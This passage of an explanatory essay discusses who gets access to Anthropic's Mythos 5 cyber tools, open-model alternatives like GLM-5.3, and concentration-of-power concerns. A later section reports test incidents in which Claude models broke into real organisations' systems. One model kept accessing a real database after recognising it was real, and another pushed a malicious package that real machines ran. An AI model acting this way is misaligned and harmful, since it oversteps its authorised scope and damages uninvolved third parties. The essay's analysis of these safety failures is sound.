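Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai objects to restricted access, arguing that a few companies with closed models should not control advanced defensive tools and that open-source developers and small security teams should have them too. The objection was strong in April because Glasswing's launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Platformer reported that participants got $100 million in credits for using Mythos, while open-source security efforts got a $4 million donation.

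In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a further $35 million in credits for open-source security. Small hospitals, local utilities and individual maintainers can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

The higher tiers still favour established firms. A small testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Glasswing's existing members, by contrast, move to Specialized Access without new approval for current models. These requirements make sense for tools that can build exploits, but they will exclude some capable people. Anyone Anthropic excludes, rightly or wrongly, can download GLM-5.3 instead.

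Other critics worry more about who controls access than about who receives it. After the April announcement, the journalist Kelsey Piper observed that a private company now had powerful exploits for almost every well-known piece of software. Platformer added that this concentrates risk as well as power, because thieves have more reason to steal the model. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

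Anthropic partly addresses this by sharing the most sensitive decisions with the US government. This gives a public authority some say, but it creates a difficulty for other countries. A European company that tests power grids, for example, needs a review involving the US government before it can use the least restricted version of Claude. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad. Anthropic alone decides who can use the two lower tiers, and an applicant it rejects can only apply to it again.

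Downloaded models avoid this dependence. Vonk, who often argues for running models at home, values them because no company can take them away, raise their price or quietly change them. He recognises that this also makes GLM-5.3 dangerous.

The best-known people on each side have money at stake. Jensen Huang wants the US to develop more open models, and his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that run them. Dario Amodei, who favours caution, runs Anthropic, which earns money from closed models. These interests don't make either position wrong, but they are a reason to check the evidence behind both.

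### Break-ins during Anthropic's own tests

Vetting keeps out people who mean harm, but it can't prevent accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests with the security company Irregular.

The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test machines online. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to a break-in.

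Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. It recognised that the system was real but continued. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An "internal research test model" scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

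Anthropic does not describe that last model as the one behind the October exploits. They could be the same model, since the labels are nearly the same and the dates are compatible. But Anthropic says in its July post that it routinely tests prototypes like this one, so there may well have been several. It also says there that it did not plan to release this one generally.

Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to clarify that the models had not escaped from their test environment. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, also blames faulty test environments and argues that years-old security standards would have prevented such failures. He suggests Congress could require companies to report these incidents. Anthropic's incidents support his suggestion, because two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told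 them, and Anthropic could not at first reach the third.

The same kind of accident could happen to a customer. Anthropic ran these tests without its usual safeguards, which it says would have blocked the break-ins. Red Team customers also work with most of those safeguards off. They have to declare that they control their machines' outgoing connections, a protection that was missing from Anthropic's tests. But they could be mistaken, as Anthropic and Irregular were when they believed their test machines were offline.
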